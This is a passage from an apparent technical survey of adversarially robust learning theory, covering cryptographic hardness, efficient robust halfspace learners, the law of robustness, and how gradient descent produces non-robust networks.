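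*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) notes that when the data are Gaussian, efficient algorithms can learn to predict about as accurately as the best robust function in a class, but the classifier they output may not be robust itself. Even for data this regular, the paper leaves open whether some classes of robust functions can be learned efficiently only through non-robust classifiers, and whether every robust function has a good approximation that is both robust and easy to compute.

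The converse is also limited to opponents who are both efficient and universal. Efficiency is a mild condition, since perturbations that nobody can find do no harm. A universal opponent has one method of perturbing examples that defeats every efficient classifier, without access to the classifier itself. The random noise in the parity task works this way, but attacks on image classifiers usually use the gradients of the network they target.

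Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether the hardness of robust classification implies one-way functions when the opponent may consult the classifier. They can show that for every time limit T, some opponent defeats all classifiers that run within T, but this opponent may need more time than the classifiers, so the result is not enough for their proof. Photographs could therefore be hard to classify robustly against attacks tailored to each network without yielding any cryptography. The optimistic interpretation remains a reasonable guess, but the theorem does not cover these tailored attacks, which prompted the question.

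### Opponents with limited computing power

Robust error counts every bad point in the perturbation set, including those that no feasible search could find. In principle, a defender could rely on the opponent's computational limits, as cryptography does. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) studied whether this can work in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. Discouragingly, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already shown that when the coordinates of the input are independent, a polynomial-time attack that flips bits in only a vanishing fraction of them can find the errors that concentration of measure guarantees.

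Garg and colleagues constructed a task in which the opponent's limits do help. They start from any classifier that is accurate but fragile when an opponent changes a few coordinates, and protect its inputs with digital signatures. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The construction works as follows:

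1. For each example x, the process that generates the data creates a new pair of keys and signs x.
2. It attaches the signature and the public key to x, with the public key in an error-correcting code.
3. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the check fails, it rejects the input as tampered with. Otherwise, it outputs the original classifier's label for x.

An opponent who changes x must also produce a valid signature for the new version, which no efficient algorithm can do. The opponent could get around this by substituting their own public key, but because of the code, that takes more changes than the radius allows. An efficient opponent can therefore cause almost no errors beyond those the classifier already makes. An opponent with unlimited time can forge a signature by trying every possible one, and signatures are short enough for the forgery to fit within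 the radius, so the new classifier is about as fragile against this opponent as the old one.

An opponent can make the classifier reject any input by spoiling its signature. That may be acceptable for a document scanner, but not for a car, which has to respond to road signs. For such cases, Garg and colleagues built another task with two labels and no option to reject, in which the error rate is close to 0 against efficient opponents and about 50% against opponents with unlimited computing power.

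They also proved that this kind of protection always depends on computational hardness. If a classifier for efficiently generated data does noticeably better against efficient opponents than against unlimited ones, then one can efficiently generate logic puzzles that have solutions no efficient algorithm can find.

The construction mainly proves that a defence is possible. It would be hard to use on photographs, because someone must sign each input before the opponent can reach it, and the light entering a camera is unsigned. Signing also leaves the original classifier unchanged, so it doesn't make the labels depend on more robust features of the image. Garg and colleagues leave open whether the approach can help with practical problems such as image classification.

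### Quantum computers and the factoring records of 2026

A large enough quantum computer would break the quadratic residuosity assumption, because Shor's algorithm would let it factor N in polynomial time, and anyone who knows the factors of N can easily recognise quadratic residues modulo N. The later tasks do not depend on this assumption.

| Task | Assumption behind its hardness | Known polynomial-time quantum attack |
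|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor generator | Quadratic residuosity | Yes, Shor's algorithm |
| Code with a pseudorandom function | One-way functions exist | None that works in general |
| Code with a random table | None | Impossible |
| Noisy parity checks | LPN | None |
| Lattice version of the parity task | LWE | None |

The factoring records of 2026 do not weaken the quadratic residuosity assumption. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA encryption, lists three records that year, for numbers of 862, 895 and 896 bits. All three used the number field sieve, an established method whose running time grows faster than any polynomial. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that for the largest, Stephen Weis had the AI model Claude adapt existing software to run on graphics processors, and that the computation took ten days and about 30 processor-years. The website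 estimates that a 2,048-bit number would be about 35 billion times harder to factor with the same method. The assumption concerns how the difficulty grows with the length of N, which faster hardware and software do not change.

An announcement in December 2026 may matter more. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring. If the discovery is a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers, the quadratic residuosity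 assumption is false and the hardness proof for the trapdoor generator fails. A weakness in RSA could also fall well short of such an algorithm.

The case for the hardness of lattice problems weakened somewhat in November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured versions of LWE in only slightly worse than polynomial time. The lattice task of Degwekar and colleagues uses the unstructured version, for which Anthropic reported no better quantum attack. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, regards the lack of a better attack as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices.

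OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not contradict any of these assumptions. The hypothesis was that satisfiability, a standard hard problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time to solve. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, and the assumptions here require only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the tasks in question. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the best guarantee is no better than trying every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

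## Classes that can and cannot be learned robustly in polynomial time

Researchers designed the tasks based on cryptography and hidden directions to be hard. For standard classes such as linear classifiers, the difficulty often depends on a smaller problem: given one classifier and one example, find a point in the perturbation set that the classifier gets wrong, or prove that there is none. An efficient algorithm for this problem can often be turned into an efficient learner.

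### From a test to a learner

For linear classifiers, also called halfspaces, the obstacle is computation rather than sample size. When the perturbation set is a ball in some norm, RERM needs at most on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/α² examples. In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) show how to carry out RERM in the realizable setting, where some weight vector w satisfies y⟨w, z⟩ > 0 for every training example (x, y) and every z in U(x).

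These conditions are infinite in number, but the weight vectors that satisfy them form a convex set, since the average of two solutions is also a solution. The ellipsoid method can search such a set with nothing more than the test:

1. Start with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains solutions, and let w be its centre.
2. Run the test on every training example. If w passes every time, stop.
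3. Otherwise, the test returns a point z with y⟨w, z⟩ ≤ 0. Every solution w′ has y⟨w′, z⟩ > 0, so all the solutions lie in the same half of the ellipsoid.
4. Enclose that half in a new ellipsoid of smaller volume, and return to step 2.

The ellipsoid method finds a solution after at most on the order of d²b rounds, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions and the data. Adversarial training follows a similar loop, but its attack can miss bad points. Because the ellipsoid method's test never misses one, the method is certain to end with no robust errors on the training set.

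For an ℓ∞ ball, the test only needs to compare y⟨w, x⟩ with ε‖w‖₁. For other convex perturbation sets, a separation procedure is enough. It takes a point z and either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a plane separating z from U(x). The points of U(x) that w mislabels form a convex set, and a second run of the ellipsoid method finds one of them or shows that there are none. In principle, the method also works for a non-convex U(x), because a linear classifier that is right on a set of points is also right on all their averages. Handling rotated images, for example, would require a separation procedure for the set of all averages of the rotated versions.

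Montasser and colleagues also proved a near-converse. An algorithm that efficiently determines whether any given linear classifier makes a robust error at x can be used to build an approximate separation procedure for U(x). To test whether a point z is in U(x), the procedure searches among the linear classifiers that label all of U(x) positive for one that labels z negative. If there is one, its boundary separates z from U(x). If there is none, z is in U(x) or very close to it. This is not a full converse because a learner might find a robust classifier without being able to evaluate robust errors.

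### Quadratic classifiers, where the test is hard

A degree-2 polynomial threshold function outputs the sign of a quadratic polynomial, such as x₁² − 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂ − 1. Without an adversary, such functions are easy to learn because the polynomial is linear in its coefficients. A learner can treat each product of two coordinates as an extra input and find the coefficients by linear programming. The ellipsoid method would also work for robust learning if the learner could efficiently test whether an allowed perturbation of a training example makes a candidate classifier misclassify it. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) uses the method for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ perturbations and shows that this test is the obstacle for quadratic ones.

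The test has to find the maximum of a quadratic polynomial over a cube, which is NP-hard. Any graph defines such a polynomial, with one variable for each vertex and a term −xᵢxⱼ for each edge. The maximum occurs at a corner of the cube, and each corner splits the vertices into two groups. The maximum therefore gives the largest number of edges that can run between two groups, which is NP-hard to compute.

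Learning may be easy even when testing a classifier's robustness is hard, because the learner could choose a classifier that is easy to test. If all the data sat at a single point, for example, a constant classifier would do. Awasthi and colleagues therefore constructed on the order of d² examples that force any robust quadratic classifier to be close to a given polynomial. A learner's success or failure on these examples then solves the maximisation problem. They conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can robustly learn this class, even when some member has zero robust error, unless NP = RP (which would mean randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP). Even achieving a constant robust error below 1/4 is hard. The theorem covers only learners that output a quadratic classifier, so an efficient improper learner, which could output another kind of classifier, may still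 exist.

Learning becomes efficient again if the learner only has to be robust within a smaller radius. Awasthi and colleagues replace each coordinate of the perturbation with a vector of length at most ε, which gives a convex problem whose optimum is at least the true maximum. They then randomly convert the vectors back into numbers. The resulting perturbation has a good chance of reaching that optimum, but its coordinates vary like Gaussians with a standard deviation of up to ε. The largest of d such numbers is typically about ε√(2 ln d), or 4ε when d = 3,072.

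The approximate test therefore either finds a bad point within a distance on the order of ε√(log d) or proves that there is none within ε. With the ellipsoid method, this gives a polynomial-time learner whose guaranteed radius is smaller than ε by a factor on the order of √(log d). If some NP problems cannot be solved in even slightly more than polynomial time, any efficient proper learner must have a guaranteed radius smaller than ε by at least a factor of some small power of log d.

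### Linear classifiers with wrong labels

A single wrong label can make it impossible to fit every training example, which leaves the ellipsoid method with no feasible solution to find. The mildest case is random noise, where each label flips independently with probability η below 1/2. If a linear classifier had zero robust error before the flips, its robust error on the noisy labels is η, and the learner has to achieve a robust error within α of η.

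Montasser and colleagues do this in polynomial time for every ℓp norm by minimising a convex loss. The loss depends on the score y⟨w, x⟩, with w scaled so that an example is robustly correct when its score exceeds ε. The loss falls as the score rises, more steeply below ε than above it, with the two slopes in the ratio 1 − λ to λ, where λ is slightly above η.

With 10% noise, the ratio is about nine to one. When the classifier puts an input far on the correct side of the boundary, nine times out of ten the label is right and pulls the score up slightly. One time in ten the label is wrong and pulls the score down nine times as hard. These pulls cancel on average, so wrong labels far from the boundary barely move it, while inputs near the boundary or on the wrong side still affect it. The guarantee holds at a slightly smaller radius than the original classifier's, such as 0.99ε.

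Learning is much harder under agnostic noise, which allows any pattern of wrong labels. Getting within α of the best linear classifier's robust error at the full radius ε is intractable under standard assumptions. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi therefore relax the goal in two ways in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) and *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020). The learner only has to be robust at a radius of, say, 0.9ε, and its robust error may be up to 1.1 times the lowest that any linear classifier achieves at radius ε, plus α. The inputs lie in the unit ball of the chosen norm.

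The 2019 algorithm handles ℓ2 perturbations in time 2^Õ(1/ε²) multiplied by a polynomial in d/α, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The 2020 algorithm removes those factors and handles ℓp perturbations for every fixed p ≥ 2. For ℓ∞, it takes time d^O(1/ε²) multiplied by a polynomial in 1/α. All these times are polynomial in d when ε is constant, but the exponents are large. Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, 2^(1/ε²) is about 10^30 and d^(1/ε²) is about 10^349.

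The 2020 algorithm relies on an online learner, which sees examples one at a time and updates its classifier after each mistake. If some linear classifier is robustly right on every example, this learner makes at most M mistakes. The agnostic algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the online learner on a list of examples, which is empty at first, to get a classifier.
2. With probability 1/2, or if the classifier makes no robust errors on the training data, output it and stop.
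3. Otherwise, pick one of its robust errors at random, add that example to the list, and return to step 1.

If the current classifier has more than 1.1 times the lowest robust error, at least one in eleven of its errors is on an example that the best classifier gets right. A run that picks only such examples can make at most M picks before it reaches a good classifier, because the best classifier gets every example on the list right. Such a run has probability at least about (1/22)^(M + 1), so the algorithm has to repeat the procedure a number of times exponential in M.

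### Why ℓ∞ perturbations cost more

M is on the order of p/ε² for a fixed p, but on the order of (log d)/ε² for ℓ∞. Since the running time is exponential in M, the log d factor raises it from 2^O(1/ε²) to d^O(1/ε²).

The log d comes from the number of candidate classifiers. Under ℓ∞, the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. If we sample on the order of 1/ε² coordinates in proportion to those values, the sample average is close to the full score for most inputs. But the weights are unknown, so the learner has to consider about d^O(1/ε²) possible choices of coordinates. Under ℓ2, a random projection to roughly 1/ε² dimensions preserves most scores, and the number of candidates after the projection doesn't depend on d.

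Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved lower bounds that nearly match these running times, but the assumptions behind them have since failed. The 2019 bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis for randomised algorithms. Under that assumption, a proper learner within any constant factor of the lowest robust error needs time of about 2^((1/ε)^(2−o(1))), where o(1) shrinks to zero with ε. The 2020 bound, for ℓ∞, assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH), that telling satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses takes exponential time. Under Gap-ETH, no proper learner can reduce the exponent of d below the order of 1/ε² if it must stay within a factor of 1.5 of the lowest robust error and give up only a small share of the radius.

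OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 refutes the first hypothesis. It also refutes Gap-ETH, because an algorithm that decides satisfiability exactly also solves the easier gap problem. The proofs are still valid, but their premises are false, so they no longer establish that ℓ∞ is harder than ℓ2 for proper learners. The algorithm does not make learning faster, because the proofs turn a fast learner into a fast satisfiability algorithm, not the reverse.

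A hardness bound almost as strong as the one from 2019 would still hold if satisfiability with n variables takes more than 2^(n^c) steps for every c below 1. Assuming only that NP differs from RP, Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no proper learner can come within a constant factor in time polynomial in d, 1/α and 1/ε. That assumption is unproved, but the new algorithm doesn't contradict it.

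### Agnostic learning on Gaussian data

The hardness proofs use specially built distributions, so one can instead assume well-behaved inputs. When the inputs are Gaussian, polynomial regression can come within α of the best linear classifier's standard classification error, under agnostic noise, in time d^Õ(1/α²). It fits a polynomial of degree about 1/α² to the labels, then classifies inputs by comparing the polynomial's value with a threshold.

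*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) points out that this classifier may be fragile. With α = 0.1, for example, the polynomial could be the product of 100 coordinates, which changes sign whenever one coordinate does. For about 55% of Gaussian inputs, at least one of the 100 coordinates is within 0.01 of zero. For a linear classifier, fewer than 1% of inputs are that close to the boundary.

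Lange and Vasilyan make the output robust with the same running time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. They restrict the regression to polynomials whose output seldom changes under random noise, then correct the resulting classifier by flipping the label of any point whose random neighbours mostly have the other label. The share of inputs within ε of the corrected boundary is on the order of ε + α. The correction suits linear classifiers but can destroy other shapes. If the positive class is a band much thinner than ε, every point in the band has mostly negative neighbours, so the correction labels the whole band negative.

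In November 2026, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* extended the result to every function for which the probability of lying within a distance r of the boundary is at most Kr, for all r. A natural approach would be to limit how much the polynomial varies over the ball around each input, but computing that variation is NP-hard, as it was for quadratic classifiers. The new algorithm instead learns a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate, where Q(x, 0) predicts the label. It requires Q to rise at least as fast in a as in any direction of x. Going from (x, ε) to (z, 0), with z within ε of x, therefore cannot raise Q, because the loss from lowering a is at least as large as any gain from moving x. The same argument in the other direction gives

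Q(x, −ε) ≤ Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, ε).

The learner can then limit the average gap between the two ends, which is easy to compute. In effect, it learns a robustness test along with the classifier. The full algorithm enforces the requirement only approximately and smooths Q to compensate. According to the paper, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the extra coordinate.

The learned classifier's standard error is within α of the best such function's, and the fraction of inputs within ε of the classifier's decision boundary is at most a constant times Kε. When Kε is at most on the order of α, the algorithm runs in time d^Õ(K²/α²), which matches an SQ lower bound for non-robust agnostic learning up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The theorem answers the paper's question about Gaussian data by showing that efficient learning of these classes never requires a non-robust classifier.

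K is a constant for Euclidean balls and on the order of √(log m) for intersections of m linear classifiers. For general convex sets, K can be as large as d^(1/4), which makes the running time exponential in roughly √d. Even with K = 1 and α = 0.1, the exponent of d is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the algorithm is far from practical.

### Monotone conjunctions

Monotone conjunctions, which output 1 when all their chosen bits are 1, are one of the simplest classes in learning theory. Yet Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, under the exact-in-the-ball convention, these conjunctions are robustly learnable only if the opponent can flip at most on the order of log d bits. Against a stronger opponent, the learner needs too many examples.

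Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the target is one of two conjunctions of 40 bits each, with no bits in common. Each conjunction outputs 1 with probability 2^−40, so a million training examples will almost certainly all have the label 0, whichever conjunction is the target. Suppose also that the opponent can flip up to 20 bits. A random input has at least 20 of the second conjunction's bits on with probability 56%, and the opponent can then turn on the rest. The second conjunction then outputs 1, while the first almost certainly still outputs 0. Any classifier's label for the altered input is wrong for one of the two targets, so its robust error is at least 28% for at least one of them.

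If the length of the conjunctions grows faster than log d, examples labeled 1 are too rare to appear in any sample of polynomial size. An opponent who can flip half as many bits as the conjunction has variables then defeats every learner, however much computation it uses. A learner that could request the label of any string could find the conjunction by starting with all bits on and turning them off one at a time to see which ones change the label.

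When the opponent can flip only on the order of log d bits, the usual algorithm for learning conjunctions still works. It starts with the conjunction of all d bits and drops a bit whenever an example with the label 1 has that bit off. The result always includes the target's bits, so it can be wrong only where the target outputs 1. If the target is short, there are enough examples with the label 1 to remove the extra bits. If the target is long, the opponent can almost never reach a string where the target outputs 1. For instance, if the target has 200 bits, a string typically has about 100 of them off, and 10 flips cannot turn them all on. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that robust learning against this many flips is possible for all distributions in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor.

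The 2026 sample bounds of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri do not contradict this result, because they use the constant-in-the-ball convention, which gives very different results for the same example. Under this convention, with 20 flips, the 40-bit target itself has a robust error of 56%, because the opponent can make it output 1 on inputs labeled 0, while a classifier that always outputs 0 is almost perfect. The class has V = d, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough, but the learner doesn't have to find out which bits the target uses.

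The table lists the results for these classes. The conjunction results use the exact-in-the-ball convention.

| Class | Perturbation | Noise and data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Norm balls with an efficient separation procedure | No noise | Polynomial time |
| Linear | ℓp, including ℓ∞ | Random label flips | Polynomial time, at a radius slightly below ε |
| Linear | ℓp, fixed p ≥ 2 | Agnostic | 2^O(1/ε²) · poly(d/α), with relaxed radius and error |
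| Linear | ℓ∞ | Agnostic | d^O(1/ε²) · poly(1/α), with relaxed radius and error |
| At most Kr of the data within r of the boundary | ℓ2 | Agnostic, Gaussian inputs | d^Õ(K²/α²) if Kε is at most on the order of α |
| Degree-2 polynomial thresholds | ℓ∞ | No noise | Hard for proper learners if NP ≠ RP; polynomial time if the radius shrinks by about √(log d) |
| Monotone conjunctions | On the order of log d flips | No noise, uniform and similar inputs | Polynomially many examples are enough |
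| Monotone conjunctions | More than on the order of log d flips | No noise, uniform inputs | No polynomial number of examples is enough |

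## Network size and gradient descent

The efficient learners for linear classifiers depend on a test that finds every bad point. Neural networks have no such test, and training can fail to produce a robust network for two further reasons. The network may have too few parameters to fit its training data smoothly. Even with enough parameters, gradient descent may produce a fragile network when a robust one fits the data equally well.

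### The law of robustness

If a network has Lipschitz constant L over the whole input space and outputs +1 at a training example, its output stays positive at every point closer than 1/L to that example. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a small L requires many parameters.

Suppose there are m examples in d dimensions, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1 and labels between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, and σ² is the part of their variance that no function of the input can predict. If a function with p parameters has a mean squared training error below σ² by an amount g, then up to logarithmic factors

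L ≥ (g/σ) · √(md/p).

About m parameters are usually enough to fit m labels, but the function must then be steep, with a Lipschitz constant L on the order of √d, where d is the input dimension. Keeping L bounded as d grows takes on the order of md parameters.

The theorem assumes that the parameters have limited size and that the output changes smoothly with them. It also assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. Gaussians, spheres and mixtures of such distributions qualify. For random labels of +1 and −1, the proof goes roughly as follows:

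1. Fix one function before seeing the data. Its values cluster around their average, which cannot be close to both +1 and −1. For at least one of the two labels, the function therefore comes near that label with probability at most about e^(−d/L²).
2. About half the examples have that label, and the function must match all of them. The probability of this is at most about e^(−md/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
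3. Among K such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most K·e^(−md/L²).
4. A fine grid of parameter settings can stand in for the whole family, and ln K is then about p. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about md/L², which is the same as L ≥ √(md/p).

The proof does not depend on how the network is trained, so the law applies to any training method that brings the error below the noise level. Stopping training before that point avoids the law. Bubeck and Sellke point out that compressing a large robust network into a small one does not avoid it, unless the large network is exponentially large.

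### The numbers for CIFAR-10

With 50,000 training images and 3,072 pixel values, md is about 1.5 × 10^8. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor g/σ, a network with 50,000 parameters has an L of at least 55, and one with 1.5 million has an L of at least 10. Lowering L to 1 requires about 150 million parameters.

This estimate is probably too high. A perfect fit has g = σ², so the factor g/σ equals σ. If a random 1% of the labels are wrong, σ² is about 0.04, and 6 million parameters are enough to allow L = 1. The relevant dimension may also be much smaller than the number of pixel values. If the images behave like 28-dimensional data, as the distances between neighbouring images suggest, md is only 1.4 million before correcting for noise.

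*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with an explicit constant of 1/512. For a network with 50,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, its lower bound on L is at most 0.06. That is too low to be informative, because fitting +1 and −1 at two inputs √2 apart requires an L of at least 1.4. The law is therefore more useful for predicting how the necessary size grows than for calculating the size a particular dataset needs. Bubeck and Sellke called it "highly speculative" to apply the law to real data. They estimated that ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion.

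### Weaker assumptions

Some ordinary distributions do not satisfy isoperimetry, such as one with independent Laplace coordinates, whose tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. Peter proved that the law still holds for such data, but only if the network has at most about 16 parameters per example. For larger networks the bound weakens to the order of m√d/p, and Peter constructed a case with very large p in which the weaker bound is the true one.

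*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption. Peter reports that it proves L is at least on the order of m^(1/d) for any distribution on a bounded region, whatever the number of parameters. This bound is very weak in high dimensions. When m is 50,000 and d is 3,072, m^(1/d) is about 1.004.

The limit on parameter size is harder to remove. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks that violate the law by using enormous weights. For two layers, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that the law holds for weights of any size. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved this up to a logarithmic factor for networks made of linear pieces. Each neuron in such a network bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel out. A function with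 Lipschitz constant L therefore has no bend sharper than 2L, however large the weights are, which allowed Shmalo to count functions instead of weights. Fitting m training examples with w neurons requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(m/w), so a smooth fit takes roughly one neuron per example.

### A smooth fit is not a robust classifier

Bubeck and Sellke show that the law is nearly the best possible by constructing a smooth function with m(d + 1) parameters. The function has a bump at each training example, whose height is the example's label and which falls to 0 at a distance of 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about √2 apart, so no bump reaches another training example, and the function fits every label with a constant L.

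But nearly every new input is also more than 1 away from all the training examples, so the function outputs 0 there. It memorises the training data smoothly but doesn't generalise. The law relates a network's size to its training error and smoothness, and Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robust error on new data as an open problem.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made part of that connection. Suppose each label of +1 or −1 is wrong with probability 5%, which makes σ² = 0.19, and a function with L = 1 fits the training labels exactly. If the opponent can move inputs by 0.1, the output at a training example changes by at most 0.1, so the robust squared error on the training set is at most 0.01. The robust squared error on new data is at least 0.19, because no function can predict the noise. A smooth function that fits noise therefore has a gap between its robust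 training and test errors when the radius is small enough.

More and colleagues then convert this gap into a lower bound on L. For all smooth functions together, the bound is again on the order of m^(1/d). For only those functions with a small robust error, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius and gets weaker as the radius grows. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, and they note that including it would require a further assumption such as isoperimetry. Their result is useful for understanding robust overfitting, but it doesn't show that a larger network has a lower robust error.

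A Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for a classifier, because multiplying a network's score by 100 multiplies the constant by 100 without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Its theorem applies to a finite family of K classifiers, with ln K in place of p. If p is at least m and a classifier's training error is below the lowest true error in the family by a fixed amount, its stability is at most on the order of √(p/(md)). Fitting the data with high stability therefore takes about md parameters, as in the original law. The theorem covers networks with discrete outputs or weights, and a version for infinite families uses the score's margin divided by its Lipschitz constant.

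A classifier's stability S, the average distance from an example to the decision boundary, gives a lower bound on its robust error. If the classifier is right throughout a ball of radius ε around an example, that example must be at least ε from the boundary. At most a share S/ε of examples can be that far away, so the robust error is at least 1 − S/ε. With S = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, for example, it is at least 80%.

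High stability does not guarantee a good classifier, however. A classifier that answers −1 everywhere except in small balls around the positive training examples is very stable, because nearly every new input gets the label −1 and is far from those balls. For a single Gaussian split evenly between two labels, concentration already limits the stability of classifiers of any size to about 1/√d. The new law is more informative for mixtures, such as one Gaussian per class, and von Berg and colleagues say it extends to them.

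### Robustness on the whole distribution

Other lower bounds on size do not involve smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke cite a 2019 theorem by Gao and colleagues, which shows that a family of classifiers needs a VC dimension of at least order md to robustly fit any labelling of any m well-separated, d-dimensional inputs. This bound covers only robustness on the training set, and a classifier that is robust on new inputs may need to be far larger.

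Tasks with a random table φ are an extreme case, because the earlier count of programs also applies to networks. With 60 binary coordinates and 32 bits per parameter, a robust network for most tables needs at least 2^60/32 parameters, or about 36 quadrillion. Allowing a small error reduces this only by a constant factor. A classifier that is accurate but not robust needs only one weight. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) also attribute the difficulty to expressive power and prove that robustness can require large networks.

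A large network can still be fragile. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on random-feature models, which fix a random first layer and train only the last. By that work's measure of sensitivity, these models are never robust, however many parameters they have. But certain linearised networks become robust once the number of parameters, p, reaches about md.

### How gradient descent chooses a network

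When many networks fit the training data, the training method determines which one is learned. In a two-layer ReLU network, each neuron computes a linear function of the input, replaces negative values with 0, and passes the result to a weighted sum. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights raises the score of each example's correct class and lowers the logistic loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction converges. As they grow, the examples with the lowest scores come to account for most of the loss, so they have the most influence on further training.

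Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that the direction of the weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for margin maximisation. This is the problem of finding the weights θ with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a score y·N(x) of at least 1, where N(x) is the network's output.

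For a linear classifier, ℓ2 robustness requires the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. Each example is then at least 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so minimizing ‖w‖₂ maximizes this guaranteed distance.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that margin maximisation can have the opposite effect in a two-layer ReLU network. Their m training examples have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. More exactly, if s is the largest inner product between two examples, in absolute value, m may be at most (d + 1)/(3(s + 1)). Each label must also belong to at least a fixed share of the examples. They proved two things about such data:

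- Some network classifies every training example correctly and withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d. It has one neuron for each example, with a bias that keeps the neuron switched off for all the others.
- In every network that satisfies the margin conditions, whatever its width, a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m) changes the label of every training example. The same perturbation works for all of them, up to its sign. It points along the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label.

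Comparing the size of the weights gives a rough idea of why this happens. Suppose there are 1,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, all exactly at right angles to each other, and half of them are positive. Ignore biases, and let one unit be the smallest sum of squared weights that lets a neuron give one example a score of 1. Using a separate neuron for each of the 500 positive examples takes 500 units in total. A single neuron that points along the sum of those examples needs only √500, or about 22, units to give all of them a score of 1.

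Keeping the weights small therefore favours the shared neuron, but its output is 22 times steeper than a separate neuron's because it responds to movement along all 500 examples. If a second shared neuron handles the negative examples, a perturbation of length √(10,000/1,000), or about 3.2, can move any example to the decision boundary. Examples with different labels are 141 apart, so a better classifier could withstand perturbations of almost 71, half that distance.

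### From training points to clusters

Vardi and colleagues' theorem requires fewer examples than dimensions and covers only perturbations of the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions by replacing the single examples with k clusters. Each example is a cluster centre plus Gaussian noise, and the centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. On the order of k examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

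Gradient flow then leads to a network with almost no standard error. There is a network that withstands perturbations of length √d/8 on nearly all new examples, but the trained one fails at a length on the order of √(d/k), again at any width. The harmful perturbation depends on the cluster centres, not on the particular network or input. Similarly, in attacks on real networks, one perturbation often causes errors on many inputs and in many separately trained networks.

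The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Even if the cluster centres are exactly at right angles to each other and the noise has a standard deviation of only 1/√d in each coordinate, the theorem allows at most 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions.

These results also describe the limit of endless training, which a real network may never approach. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a tiny case in which margin maximisation does lead to the most robust network. The network has two neurons and is trained on two points, at −1 and 1, so the best boundary is at 0. For almost every starting point, gradient descent approaches this boundary at a rate of only 1/ln t after t steps. At that rate, a boundary that is off by 0.1 after a thousand steps is still off by 0.05 after about a million and by 0.025 after about a trillion.

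Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, avoid the limit by following gradient descent for a finite number of steps. They start from small random weights and train only the first layer, on clusters whose centres are at exactly right angles to each other. Each neuron ends up close to an average of cluster centres, weighted almost equally, and the network is fragile to perturbations of order √(d/k). This confirms that gradient descent finds shared neurons even before it reaches the margin conditions.

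### Changing the labels or the activation

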